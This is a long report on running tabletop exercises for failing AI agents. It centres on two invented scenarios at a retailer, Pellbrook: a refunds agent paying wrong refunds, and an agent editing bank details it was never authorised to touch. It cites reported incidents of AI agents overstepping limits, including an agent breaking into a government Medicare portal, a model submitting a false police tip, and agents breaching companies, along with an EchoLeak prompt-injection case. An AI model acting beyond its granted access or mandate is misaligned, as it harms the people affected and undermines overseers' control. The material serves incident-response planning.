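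A perfect stop control would have prevented only a tenth of the refunds, saving £3,240 in wrong payments, because nine-tenths of the time had passed before finance noticed anything. In the bank-details case, it would have prevented 160 edits and spared the clerks more than 13 hours of phone calls. More realistically, if the engineer had needed one minute after the declaration instead of 20, Pellbrook would have avoided about 28 refunds in the first exercise and 76 edits in the second.

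For the refunds agent, Pellbrook should focus on noticing wrong decisions sooner. The agent makes its first ten decisions about the recall within seven minutes, and a supervisor who checked them against the notice would probably find that about nine were wrong. Half an hour of a supervisor's time on the morning of a recall could prevent most of the loss. For the bank-detail edits, an early alert and an instant stop would help equally on these figures, so Pellbrook can start with whichever is cheaper.

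The formula assumes that the agent acts at a constant rate, which real agents often won't do. Refund requests depend on when customers read their email. If 400 of the 600 refunds had gone out by 11:00 and the rest had followed evenly, the last 40 minutes would have had about 29 refunds instead of 60, and a faster stop would have helped even less. The bank-detail edits come from a list of 500 failed refunds, so at four a minute the agent would finish by 11:05 at the latest, but the formula gives an impossible 720 edits by noon. After 11:05, stopping the agent would prevent no further edits, although somebody would still need to hold the noon transfers.

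The rate can also rise sharply. In the attack that SANS describes, the agent explored quietly for about three days, then turned one working route into many parallel ones on the fourth. An average over the four days would probably have badly understated the rate on the last day. A team that uses the formula for an agent that can start other agents should calculate with the highest rate it has seen as well as the average.

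The formula doesn't help with a single destructive action, such as the PocketOS deletion, and it helps little with very fast agents. At ten edits a second, Pellbrook's agent would have finished the whole list in 50 seconds, before a customer could complain. According to MeriTalk, participants at the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. If a company calculates that most of the harm would happen before anyone could notice, it needs a limit or an approval step that applies before the agent acts.

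### How long the same steps have taken in real incidents

The Medicare breach in Australia has the most detailed public timeline. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November 2026.

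| Step | Date and time (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June, between 4 and 5 a.m. | – |
| OpenAI has documented the incident internally | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | About 29 days |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35½ hours |
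| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September, 6 p.m. | Just over 4 days |

News reports usually give the delay before OpenAI's email as 84 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, for example, counts from 18 June to 10 September. But this count mixes time zones. In San Francisco time, the break-in happened on 18 June and the email was sent on 9 September. The interval was 83 days in either time zone. One day hardly matters here, but mixing time zones in an exercise that lasts an afternoon could make the stop appear to come before the declaration.

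About nine-tenths of the time between the break-in and the closing of the portal passed before the agency received any message. OpenAI found the incident only in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and then took another four weeks to email the agency. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion on its own. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which, according to the responsible minister, attracted hoaxes.

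Pellbrook can easily test that last step by having someone outside the security team send a message to the company's published security address on a Friday evening. The note-taker records when a person who could act on the message replies. This measures how long the company takes to respond to an outside warning, which may be the only warning it gets.

Nobody was directly harmed in the second case, but the delay was almost as long. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The police date the tip to 18 July 2026 and say Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police learned of it nine days after that, on 7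 October. The tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators, but the department still called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic could at least trace the model's authority to its written instructions. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* cites Anthropic's report that the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but "did not rule out form submissions". A company that doesn't keep old versions of an agent's instructions would have trouble finding such a gap after 72 days.

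Even keeping logs for 90 days may not be long enough. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar calls that a typical retention period, and says that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Under a 90-day rule, the record of the break-in at the Medicare portal would have expired on 17 September, and the agency's staff were still going through logs on the 18th. An organiser can check for this problem in the look-up test by asking for an entry from four months ago.

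Compiling the full list of effects can take the longest. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to reconstruct what its agents had done in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They made the second visit to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data and the third to study a more complete set.

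Their material covered mainly one week of activity, in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Their data was still missing a small part of the relevant activity. The six days understate the effort because they exclude the work the three did elsewhere and OpenAI's own investigation.

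A signed list can turn out to be incomplete. Anthropic had searched its records for tests in which its models broke into real systems, but the search missed a set of transcripts. In August 2026 it found another incident in those transcripts, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents again. Pellbrook's list of refunds would be much shorter, but the same mistake is possible if nobody checks which logs the search covered, so the person who signs the list should also state how they searched.

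None of these intervals is a fair target for a retailer. AI developers run tests at a very large scale, while Pellbrook has one refunds agent whose actions all appear in its own payments system, so it should be able to produce a first list within an hour. The published cases also leave out incidents nobody has found, so the typical time to notice one could be longer than they suggest.

### Legal deadlines

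If the changes to bank details amount to a reportable breach, Pellbrook's tightest deadline is the 72 hours UK data protection law allows, weekends included. The company could argue that it became aware of the breach at 10:10 on Thursday, when the log showed 280 edits, or at 14:00, when nobody could find an approval for the access. Counting from 10:10 is more cautious and puts the deadline at 10:10 on Sunday. If the office closes at weekends, the legal adviser has until Friday evening in practice.

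The clerks should finish their calls by then, but the adviser doesn't have to wait for them, because the law allows a company to report what it knows and add details later. In the exercise, she should say when she would start counting towards the deadline and who would send the report if she were away. The blender refunds probably don't trigger this deadline, because the agent paid customers by mistake but didn't expose or alter their data.

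A model provider that discovers a problem in its own service may have the first evidence of an incident. ExecutiveGov reports that the NIST workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notifications and vendors' responsibilities. Pellbrook can't infer from its own deadline for reporting to the regulator how soon a provider will warn it, so someone should check how many hours the contract gives the provider to send a warning, and to which address.

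The EU AI Act has separate deadlines for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The system's supplier must notify the authorities within 15 days of learning of the incident. AI CERTs, summarising draft guidance, gives shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or an incident affecting critical infrastructure. The European Commission opened a consultation on that guidance in September 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

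It is less clear when those deadlines start to apply. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty to report serious incidents is in Chapter IX, under Article 73. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 unchanged for provisions without a date of their own.

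On a literal reading, Article 73 already applies. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so it is hard to see which systems its incident-reporting duty could cover before December 2027. Before the Omnibus was formally adopted, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the duties due for delay. A supplier can reasonably plan for the later dates, but should ask a lawyer to confirm them.

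Reporting duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models remain on the original timetable, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amended Act also gives the EU's AI Office a role in receiving serious incident reports.

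A refunds agent like Pellbrook's is not on the high-risk list, so the Act sets no incident deadline for either exercise. If an EU retailer also uses AI to screen job applicants, then from 2 December 2027 it will have to tell the screening tool's supplier immediately when it identifies a serious incident. Its contact list therefore needs the supplier's incident address.

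## What the two exercises show about gaps in governance

After the two exercises, the organiser has to turn the note-taker's remarks and times into changes that somebody can make. An observation records what happened in the room, such as that at 10:15 nobody could say who may stop the agent. The gap behind this observation is a missing decision right, which is a rule about who may take a particular decision. The correction gives that right to a named role with a deputy. For example, the head of customer service may stop the agent at any hour, and the duty manager may do so if the head doesn't answer her phone.

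Organisers who don't identify the gap behind an observation tend to write corrections like "improve communication", which nobody can check later. They may also fix the wrong thing, because different gaps can produce the same observation. Suppose the players need 20 minutes to stop the agent. The facilitator can ask the engineer how long she would have taken if the managing director had ordered her to stop it immediately. If she says one minute, the players spent the other 19 finding someone to decide. If she still says 20, the company has no quick way to stop the agent, and naming a decision-maker won't help much.

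A player who forgot a limit that is in the mandate may only need a reminder. The lapse shows a gap in governance if no document contains the limit, because the next person in her job will do no better.

### Powers without a mandate or an owner

Pellbrook's refunds agent has a mandate, but it doesn't mention bank details. The players in the bank-details exercise learn at 14:00 that nobody approved the agent's power over them. The refunds exercise is very unlikely to reveal a missing mandate, because the facilitator has to state the agent's authority in the briefing. An organiser who adapts the refunds exercise to a real agent will need that agent's mandate to write the scenario, so she will discover before the exercise begins if there isn't one. Her players may still discover a missing limit, as Pellbrook's do with the daily total.

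The head of customer service owns the agent in both exercises. In the refunds exercise, the agent uses only its power to pay refunds, which has an obvious owner, so ownership of permissions doesn't come up. In the other exercise, finance set up the payments account and a developer connected the agent to it, but nobody was responsible for the combination. Pellbrook needs an owner for each permission as well as for the agent.

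The shared key also comes up only in the bank-details exercise, when the engineer offers to revoke it. In the blender-refund exercise, the engineer can switch the agent off without touching its key, so nobody has a reason to ask who else uses it. The Mitiga co-founder in TechRadar recommends giving each agent its own narrow, short-lived credential and keeping an inventory of each agent's owner, access and underlying model.

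### Two ways to disagree about an incident

The blender refunds cause harm even though the agent stays within its authority on each one. In the bank details case, the agent exceeds its authority, but nobody has found any harm. A definition of an incident can easily cover one case and leave out the other.

The shared definition that Porter, the Gartner analyst, says is missing would have to cover very different events. According to TechTarget, he mentions drifting models, prompt injection, and agents doing things nobody designed them to do. He recommends that companies write their own categories, with a playbook and dedicated roles for each. His remark that "the system is behaving as it was authorized to, but it's still creating risk" describes the blender refunds well.

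NIST's current guide to incident response, SP 800-61, is for cybersecurity incidents, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at the agency's workshop on 14 May 2026. At the same workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed distinguishing an "AI cybersecurity incident", in which an adversary compromises the AI system, from an "AI-induced incident", in which the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. The working definition of the first requires a threat, "without lawful authority", to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. SecurityWeek quotes a very similar scope for CISA's first AI exercise.

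The blender refunds fall into the second category, unless NIST limits it to harms to national security and public safety, as the slides suggest it might. The accurate edits don't clearly fit either category. The agent altered information without authority, but no adversary was involved, and there is no harm as long as the customers confirm their new account numbers. The US agencies' term "control incident" covers the edits but not the refunds.

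Brennen defines an incident as undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes "immediate or potential harm to people or property". This covers both exercises, but it would also cover a single misjudged refund. Pellbrook could instead declare an incident whenever an agent acts outside its mandate, whatever the result, and whenever suspected wrong payments from one cause exceed £2,000. It could also borrow the agencies' idea of a near-miss, which National Law Review describes as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. If a new control blocked the agent's attempt to edit bank details, for example, staff would record and investigate the attempt without having to call out the incident team.

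NIST Internal Report 8621, published in November 2026, summarises presentations and discussions from a workshop attended by more than 400 people from government, industry, academia, standards bodies and civil society. Its list of gaps therefore reflects what participants thought important and doesn't measure how common each gap is. MeriTalk quotes NIST's warning that existing response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. NIST plans to treat attacks and malfunctions separately, and has set no deadline for updating SP 800-61.

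Separate guidance makes sense for repairs, because removing an intruder takes different steps from correcting a refund rule. But responders seldom know the cause at first, so staff need one number to call and one way to declare an incident.

### Stopping an agent that is doing useful work

In the refunds exercise, wrong payments are costing Pellbrook £4,860 an hour, so nobody needs much authority to propose a stop. The bank-details exercise is harder because the agent is clearing a backlog, and revoking its key would also stop staff refunds. For an even harder test, an organiser can choose an agent that makes money, such as one that takes orders in the week before Christmas, and include a sales director who refuses to lose a day's sales over an uncertain fault.

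*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, includes a sample division of roles. The incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, legal staff advise, and the communications team is told. CoSAI expects organisations to adapt this, and Pellbrook would have to. The sample leaves out the business manager, who is the only person who knows how a stop would affect the business. It also gives the power to stop a model to someone who holds that role only during an incident, so an argument over whether there is an incident would delay the stop.

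Pellbrook should let a few named people stop the agent first and debate how to label the incident afterwards. If the engineer can't reach the head of customer service or her deputy within five minutes, she should be able to stop the agent herself without fear of blame for a false alarm. The sales director should be able to argue for a restart but not veto the stop. Brennen's list of nine topics for a response policy supports part of this arrangement. It separates the person who makes decisions during an incident from the person accountable for the response, and it lists guidance on when to keep watching a system and when to intervene.

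### Records that show the action but not its purpose

The payments system's change log shows which account edited a record and when, but not that the head of customer service had told the agent to clear the failed refunds. Similarly, the payment log in the refunds exercise records £60 paid to a card, but not that the agent relied on the heading of the recall notice. Players in both exercises therefore need information that these logs lack. For the edits, they need the assignment and the source of the agent's access, and for the refunds, they need what the agent read and how it reached its decision.

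Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what developers of agents and the companies that deploy them should keep for investigators:

- **Activity logs.** These contain every instruction to the model, the outside text it received, its reasoning trace (the working it writes out before it acts), and its answers and actions. The filters and other programs around the model need logs too, all with times and session identifiers.
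- **System records.** These include the exact model version and settings, and a log of changes to the model and the surrounding code.
- **Tool records.** For each request to a tool, these give what the agent was probably trying to achieve, how it gained access, the state of the tool before, during and after, and any errors.

A company can include a redacted version of its records in an incident report and keep the full records in case an investigator asks for them. Ezell and colleagues use these records to test for three kinds of cause. System factors come from the agent's training and design, while contextual factors come from its task, tools and information. "Cognitive errors" are failures to notice, understand, decide or act, though the term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person. Pellbrook's surplus permission is a contextual factor, since Ezell and colleagues include excessive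 access to tools in that category, and the misread recall is a cognitive error.

The framework has no separate category for the organisation's own decisions. An aviation scheme it cites has levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision, and most of Pellbrook's gaps belong there. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* is closer to what Pellbrook needs, because its list of evidence includes an "authority and delegation record". For near-misses, Eurasia Review proposes a short form that covers the assignment, the boundary crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Pellbrook could complete this form for the bank-details edits in half an hour if it had logged the assignment.

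A case study in the paper shows why the reasoning trace is worth keeping. EchoLeak was a flaw that let an attacker use a malicious email to extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden command from a genuine request, or had identified it and complied anyway. Pellbrook has the same difficulty with its recall notice. The agent may have missed the batch number in the third paragraph, or registered it and treated it as irrelevant. A clearer notice would probably fix only the first problem. Even with a trace, Pellbrook could not be sure which happened, because the trace may not match how the model reached its answer.

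The paper recommends keeping these records for a default period that a company can extend for an investigation. It suggests longer periods for agents that help with financial decisions or can use people's accounts. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements under which it normally kept nothing. Once the data is gone, a full investigation may be impossible. Pellbrook also has a good reason to keep less, because its customers' messages contain bank details. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw the same tension between evidence and privacy. Pellbrook could log a reference to each message instead of a second copy of the account number.

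The model provider may hold some of the records. According to ExecutiveGov, workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to supply evidence. Neither Pellbrook script makes players check whether their contract has these terms, because the engineer can stop the agent without the provider. The question fits the refunds exercise better, because explaining a misreading may require knowing whether the provider changed the model the night before, whereas Pellbrook's own settings explain how the agent could edit bank details. A facilitator can add an inject in which the provider replies that the contract doesn't oblige it to hand over anything. Pellbrook can correct this by adding a clause that names the records and the deadline for supplying them, then testing it with a trial request.

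### Checking decisions and undoing them

The refunds exercise shows by 15:15 that nobody at Pellbrook was assigned to read the agent's decisions on the morning of the recall. In the bank-details exercise, a supervisor who checked only whether the new account numbers were correct would have found no errors in the 40 that the clerks confirmed.

The refunds are also harder to undo, because the money has gone. In the bank-details exercise, the players have time to hold the transfers before noon only because the customer happened to complain at 09:50. If the complaint had come at 12:30, every transfer to a changed account would already have left. The players may miss this and conclude that Pellbrook can easily reverse its agents' work.

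Pellbrook could pay recall refunds at noon the next day, which would have kept all 600 in the queue when the engineer stopped the agent. Until then, the agent would have to tell customers that their claims were under review, without promising payment.

### Why one exercise gives a misleading picture

| Gap | Where players find it | Why the other exercise may miss it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
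| No written mandate for a power | Bank details, 14:00 | The facilitator states the agent's authority in the refunds briefing | Match every permission to a line of the mandate |
| No owner for a permission | Bank details, 14:00 | The power to pay refunds has an obvious owner | Name an owner for each permission |
| Shared credential | Bank details, 10:15 | The engineer can stop the refunds without revoking the key | Give the agent its own key |
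| No agreed definition of an incident | Both: refunds at 15:15, bank details at 11:30 | The refunds raise harm without an overstep, and the edits an overstep without known harm | Adopt a trigger for each |
| Nobody may stop a useful agent | Bank details, 10:15 | The loss on the refunds makes a stop easy to agree | Name a role and a deputy who can act before a declaration |
| Records omit the purpose | Both | The refunds call for what the agent read, and the edits for who set the task | Log the assignment, the inputs and the source of access |
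| No vendor duty to supply evidence | Refunds, with an added inject | Pellbrook's own settings explain the edits | Add a contract clause and test it |
| Nobody checks decisions | Refunds, 15:15 | The edits checked so far are accurate | Review the first decisions after each recall |
| No way to reverse | Refunds, 16:30 | The players can still hold the noon transfers | Delay payment of recall refunds |

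The refunds exercise mainly tests how well the agent decides and whether anyone is watching it, while the bank-details exercise mainly tests how the company granted the agent's authority and what record it kept.

If Pellbrook ran only the refunds exercise, it would probably check batch numbers, cap the daily total and have a supervisor read some decisions. These controls would not stop the agent from editing bank details the following week. The players might feel reassured about the agent's access, since the credential worked as intended all day. If Pellbrook ran only the bank-details exercise, it would end up with a key with narrow access and a complete list of permissions. At the next recall, the agent could still pay £32,400 to the wrong customers without exceeding its mandate.

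The split depends partly on how the scripts are written. Someone could add a shared key and a missing owner to the refunds exercise and cover everything in one long session. But players who discover an unintended power might blame it for every wrong refund and never ask who was reading the agent's decisions. A company with time for only one session should choose the side it knows less about. If it can't find a mandate, it should start with an exercise like the one on bank details.

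A company that takes its scenarios from published playbooks may run neither exercise. CoSAI lists failures that need no attacker, including model drift, harmful outputs and "Rogue Agentic AI", meaning an agent that takes unexpected actions. But all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data, prompt injection and the abuse of cloud credentials, and it recommends quarterly tabletop exercises based on "AI attack cases". The prompt-injection playbook starts with a scan for malicious instructions and ends if the scan finds none, so it would stop at that step in both Pellbrook cases.

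This is consistent with CoSAI's aim of limiting the damage when somebody exploits an AI system. Its playbook outline covers detection, severity, containment, recovery and communication. The outline would suit either Pellbrook case, but someone would have to write the contents. NIST may eventually help with that. Workshop participants discussed tabletop exercises on agent failures, according to ExecutiveGov, and MeriTalk reports that NIST sees exercises as one way to find out which guidance is most urgent.

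### Two completed after-action entries

Nine gaps are too many for one after-action report if Pellbrook wants to finish the work within a few months. That same afternoon, the company can name who may stop the agent, at no cost. For the corrections that take longer, it could start with one entry from each exercise. The role names, dates and targets are invented.

| | Blender refunds | Bank details |
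|---|---|---|
| Observation | Nobody read the agent's recall decisions between 09:00 and 15:00 | Nobody could say who had let the agent edit bank details |
| Gap | Checking the agent after a recall is nobody's job | Pellbrook gives agents permissions without recording who approved them |
| Correction | After ten recall refunds, the program holds the rest until a supervisor has compared those ten with the notice | The agent gets its own key, for refunds only, and a register lists each permission, its approver and the matching line of the mandate |
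| Owner | Head of customer service | Finance director |
| Due date | 15 January 2027 | 29 January 2027 |
| Measurement at the next exercise | On a test copy that misreads a new notice, the agent pays no more than ten refunds, and a supervisor who doesn't know about the fault reports it within 30 minutes | The note-taker picks three of the agent's permissions at random, and someone produces the approval for each within ten minutes. A trial edit of bank details on a test copy fails |

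Each owner has the power to make the change. The finance director owns the bank-details entry because her department set up the payments account. An engineer will do the technical work but can't decide which permissions finance is willing to grant.

An entry like "checking the agent is nobody's job" could embarrass Pellbrook in court. The lawyers writing in National Law Review advise companies to consider having counsel direct investigations and after-action reports to preserve legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain legal communications confidential. Privilege rules differ between countries, and a report that only lawyers may read is useless to the people who have to make the corrections. Pellbrook's legal adviser should decide how to handle privilege before the exercise, and the owners should at least receive the correction, the date and the measurement.

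The measurements must be able to show that a fix has failed. If the measurement were "procedure approved", the head of customer service could close her entry even if no supervisor ever looked at a refund. The result of her test can be compared directly with the exercise, in which Pellbrook took 360 minutes to notice the problem. But passing the test would show only that a supervisor can catch a gross misreading. If the agent got one case in twenty wrong, all ten decisions would look right about 60% of the time, so Pellbrook would still need the daily limit.

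## Whether tabletop exercises improve real responses

People usually leave a tabletop exercise more confident, and in some studies they also know more. There is much less evidence that they respond better to a real incident, and most of it comes from hospitals and ambulance services. No published study appears to have tested whether exercises help a company deal with a failing AI agent.

### What the health studies measured

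Researchers often sort the effects of training into four levels that Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959: reaction (whether participants liked it), learning, behaviour (whether they later acted differently at work) and results (whether the organisation did better). Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, reviewed 13 studies of exercises on treating casualties before they reach hospital. Ten measured reaction and ten measured learning, but only two measured behaviour and three measured results. In the only randomised trial, 83 paramedic students in Thailand were tested again after a week.

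The review adds a separate level for performance during the exercise, which eight studies measured. A paramedic who sorts paper casualties correctly has shown more than she could in a written test, but she hasn't yet shown that she can sort real casualties at a crash.

A tabletop exercise can raise participants' confidence without measurably improving their knowledge. Sena, Forde and colleagues (2021), in *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, surveyed doctors in specialist training before and after a two-hour exercise that 18 of them attended. Their average confidence rose from 2 to 4 out of 5, while their average score on a medical knowledge test went from 63% to 64%, a difference that could easily be chance. All 13 people who answered the second survey called the exercise an effective educational tool, but 22 had answered the first.

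*Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses* is a before-and-after study of nurses at small and medium-sized hospitals. Their average knowledge score rose from 11.41 to 16.69, and their score for competence in responding to an outbreak rose from 67.31 to 79.38. The researchers did not observe the nurses in a real outbreak.

Many evaluations are also weak as research. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 relevant studies, ten of which described a single exercise. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half the items on a quality checklist. In several, the people who developed the exercise also wrote up its lessons. Chambers and colleagues call the effect on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research".

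### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester. Two months earlier, local health services had run two mass-casualty exercises. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mostly commanders. In Exercise Socrates, a week later, ambulance and hospital staff worked in real time through a simulated attack with 187 casualties.

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their own training higher than the other 50 did, at 3.61 against 3.06 on average. When they rated their own performance on the night, the averages were 4.06 and 3.94, too close to tell apart. (The paper describes a four-point scale, though some of its averages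 exceed four, so the scores are useful only for comparing the groups.)

The survey may have missed a real benefit, because staff who had taken part in an exercise worked beside colleagues who hadn't. Some said in interviews that they had helped those colleagues through the night, which would narrow any difference between the groups. One clinician said they had learned from the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries. Another interviewee described fixing basic problems with the blood supply between the exercise and the bombing. The health services also distributed casualties among hospitals using a new plan that both exercises had tested.

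Of the 13 respondents who had attended the tabletop, Elsa, five (38%) said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 24 of the 28 (86%) who had attended Socrates. Three of those five had also attended Socrates. Of the five people who had attended only the tabletop, two reported a difference. These numbers are too small to rank the two formats, and commanders may have had less occasion than theatre staff to notice a benefit. Skryabina and colleagues conclude that they have "strong objective evidence" of an improved response, but most of their evidence is what responders said about themselves. Three of the researchers also worked for the government department that delivered the exercises, though not on the delivery teams.

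A review by Prashanth and colleagues counts a 2020 study by Skryabina's group among the few tabletop studies with evidence from a real response. But the scenario the review lists for that study, a suicide bombing with a firearms attack, matches an exercise called Socrates, which Skryabina and colleagues class as operations-based rather than discussion-based. There is therefore probably even less evidence for discussion alone than the review's count suggests.

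The police had also rehearsed, with a worse result. The Independent reports that Exercise Winchester Accord, in May 2016, included a staged attack by suicide bombers and gunmen at a Manchester shopping centre. The force duty officer, who had to run the first stage of the police response, was overwhelmed. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, found that the duty officer on the night of the bombing a year later was also overwhelmed, which the officer denied. Saunders called the 2016 exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan a better response, according to The Independent. In a November 2022 statement from Greater Manchester Police, the chief constable accepted that the force had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises.

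Winchester Accord was far more realistic than a discussion and exposed the right weakness, but nobody fixed it, whereas the hospital staff fixed their blood supply within weeks. For a company with an AI agent, fixing the weakness probably matters even more than what the players remember. If Pellbrook gives its agent a key that can't edit bank details, the protection lasts even if every player forgets the exercise. A survey of the players' knowledge would not measure that benefit.

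### Less evidence from cybersecurity

Research on cybersecurity exercises comes largely from university teaching. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, surveyed the academic publications and found that most of the exercises followed a linear format and did not systematically collect data on what trainees learned.

Software can help with the second problem. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) uses a free, browser-based platform on which learners act as an incident response team and handle several incidents at once in about 90 minutes. The study examines what predicts success in such an exercise. That success still counts as performance during training, the level that Prashanth and colleagues added.

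The nearest thing to evidence from a real cyber incident is a testimonial. *Intelligence Driven Exercises and Solutions (IDEAS)* (Fersch, 2021) presents a tabletop method from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. A hospital group with more than 20 sites used the method to rehearse a cyber extortion attack, and applied the lessons a few months later when its systems went down. The slides quote Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, as saying that every debriefing after a brief outage had mentioned the exercise. MITRE chose the example to promote its own method, and nobody knows how the hospitals would have managed without the exercise.

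### Criticisms of the format

Players can describe a response they couldn't carry out. Skryabina and colleagues cite earlier research in which practice under pressure revealed errors that discussion had missed. Labelling the time for each step as estimated or demonstrated shows which steps are untested, but the note-taker can demonstrate only a few during a meeting, so the rest stay untested.

Another objection is that the scenario's author decides which gaps the players will find. Pellbrook's players discover a shared key because somebody wrote it into the script. In a real company, that discovery would show only that the author already knew about the key. The organiser can reduce the problem by asking someone outside the agent's team to write the scenario from the actual access settings. The note-taker can also mark which findings were in the script and which were new. A new finding might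 be the finance clerk's admission that she no longer phones customers before changing their bank details, if no inject was about that.

Senior people may dominate the discussion. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites research that lists unequal power and organisational hierarchy among the barriers to practical exercises. If Pellbrook's managing director says "we'd obviously switch it off", the engineer may not mention that she has never tried. A simple precaution is for every player to write down, before anyone speaks, who is allowed to stop the agent. The note-taker can then record any disagreement, such as six players giving four different names, before senior players can influence the answers.

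Hurley, in IT Brew, quotes Brian Donohue of Daylight Security, who says that people who run an exercise without a clear plan end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with nothing measurable at the end. Howard Foard, who runs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, asks clients why they want an exercise before he agrees on objectives. In a white paper, CYGNVS, which sells an incident response platform, recommends setting success criteria in advance, such as response time and whether players escalate to the right person. For Pellbrook's bank-details exercise, one criterion could be that the players hold the noon transfers without a hint from the facilitator.

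### SimSpace's case for simulation

The broadest criticism is that discussion is the wrong way to prepare a security team. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had included tabletop exercises in his advice to companies on defending against AI-assisted attacks. SC Media's *Hastily deployed agentic security is not the answer to enterprise cyber threats*, a commentary from SimSpace, replies that "no tabletop scenario can adequately prepare security teams" for a serious breach. It calls for highly realistic simulations, which SimSpace sells.

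SimSpace reports that almost 80% of the security leaders it polled were highly confident in their "agentic cybersecurity capabilities", while security teams "of similar maturity" scored 30% for readiness in its own test environment. The commentary doesn't explain how SimSpace calculates the score. The poll and the tests covered different groups, so the figures don't show that the confident leaders were wrong about their own teams. Neither figure concerns tabletop exercises. To support its claim, SimSpace would have to compare teams that had only discussed incidents with teams that had used a simulator. It says scores tend to rise as teams run frequent simulations, but people generally improve at a test they take repeatedly.

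SimSpace is still right about technical skill, because an engineer doesn't learn to revoke a credential by describing how to do it. It also concedes that companies can, and arguably should, use tabletops to discuss chains of command and communication.

That concession covers much of what goes wrong with Pellbrook's agent. A simulated network can't show whether the finance director ever agreed to let software edit bank details, who owns that permission, or who has to tell the customers. A simulation could include these questions if its designer invited the finance director, but a designer who is testing security analysts may have no reason to. A technical test can also hide a problem that discussion reveals. If Pellbrook's engineer tests the stop on a copy of the agent, the copy will probably have its own key. She revokes it, the edits stop, and the test succeeds. She learns only from a clerk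 in the discussion that the real key also runs the staff refunds screen.

### What needs a drill, a stop test or a log replay

Discussion is good evidence of what people know, believe and agree on. A company needs a live drill, a stop test or a log replay to find out how systems behave or how people act without warning. In a log replay, the team runs old records through a new alert or limit to see when it would have triggered.

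| Finding at Pellbrook | What discussion can establish | What would test the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who may stop the agent | That the players name different people, or nobody | A live drill: call the person they have since named, at night |
| Nobody approved access to bank details | That nobody present can produce an approval | A search of access requests, and a trial edit on a test copy |
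| The agent stops 20 minutes after the declaration | An estimate | A stop test, repeated several times |
| The payout agent would still pay the refunds | That somebody remembers the noon run | A stop test with copies of both agents running |
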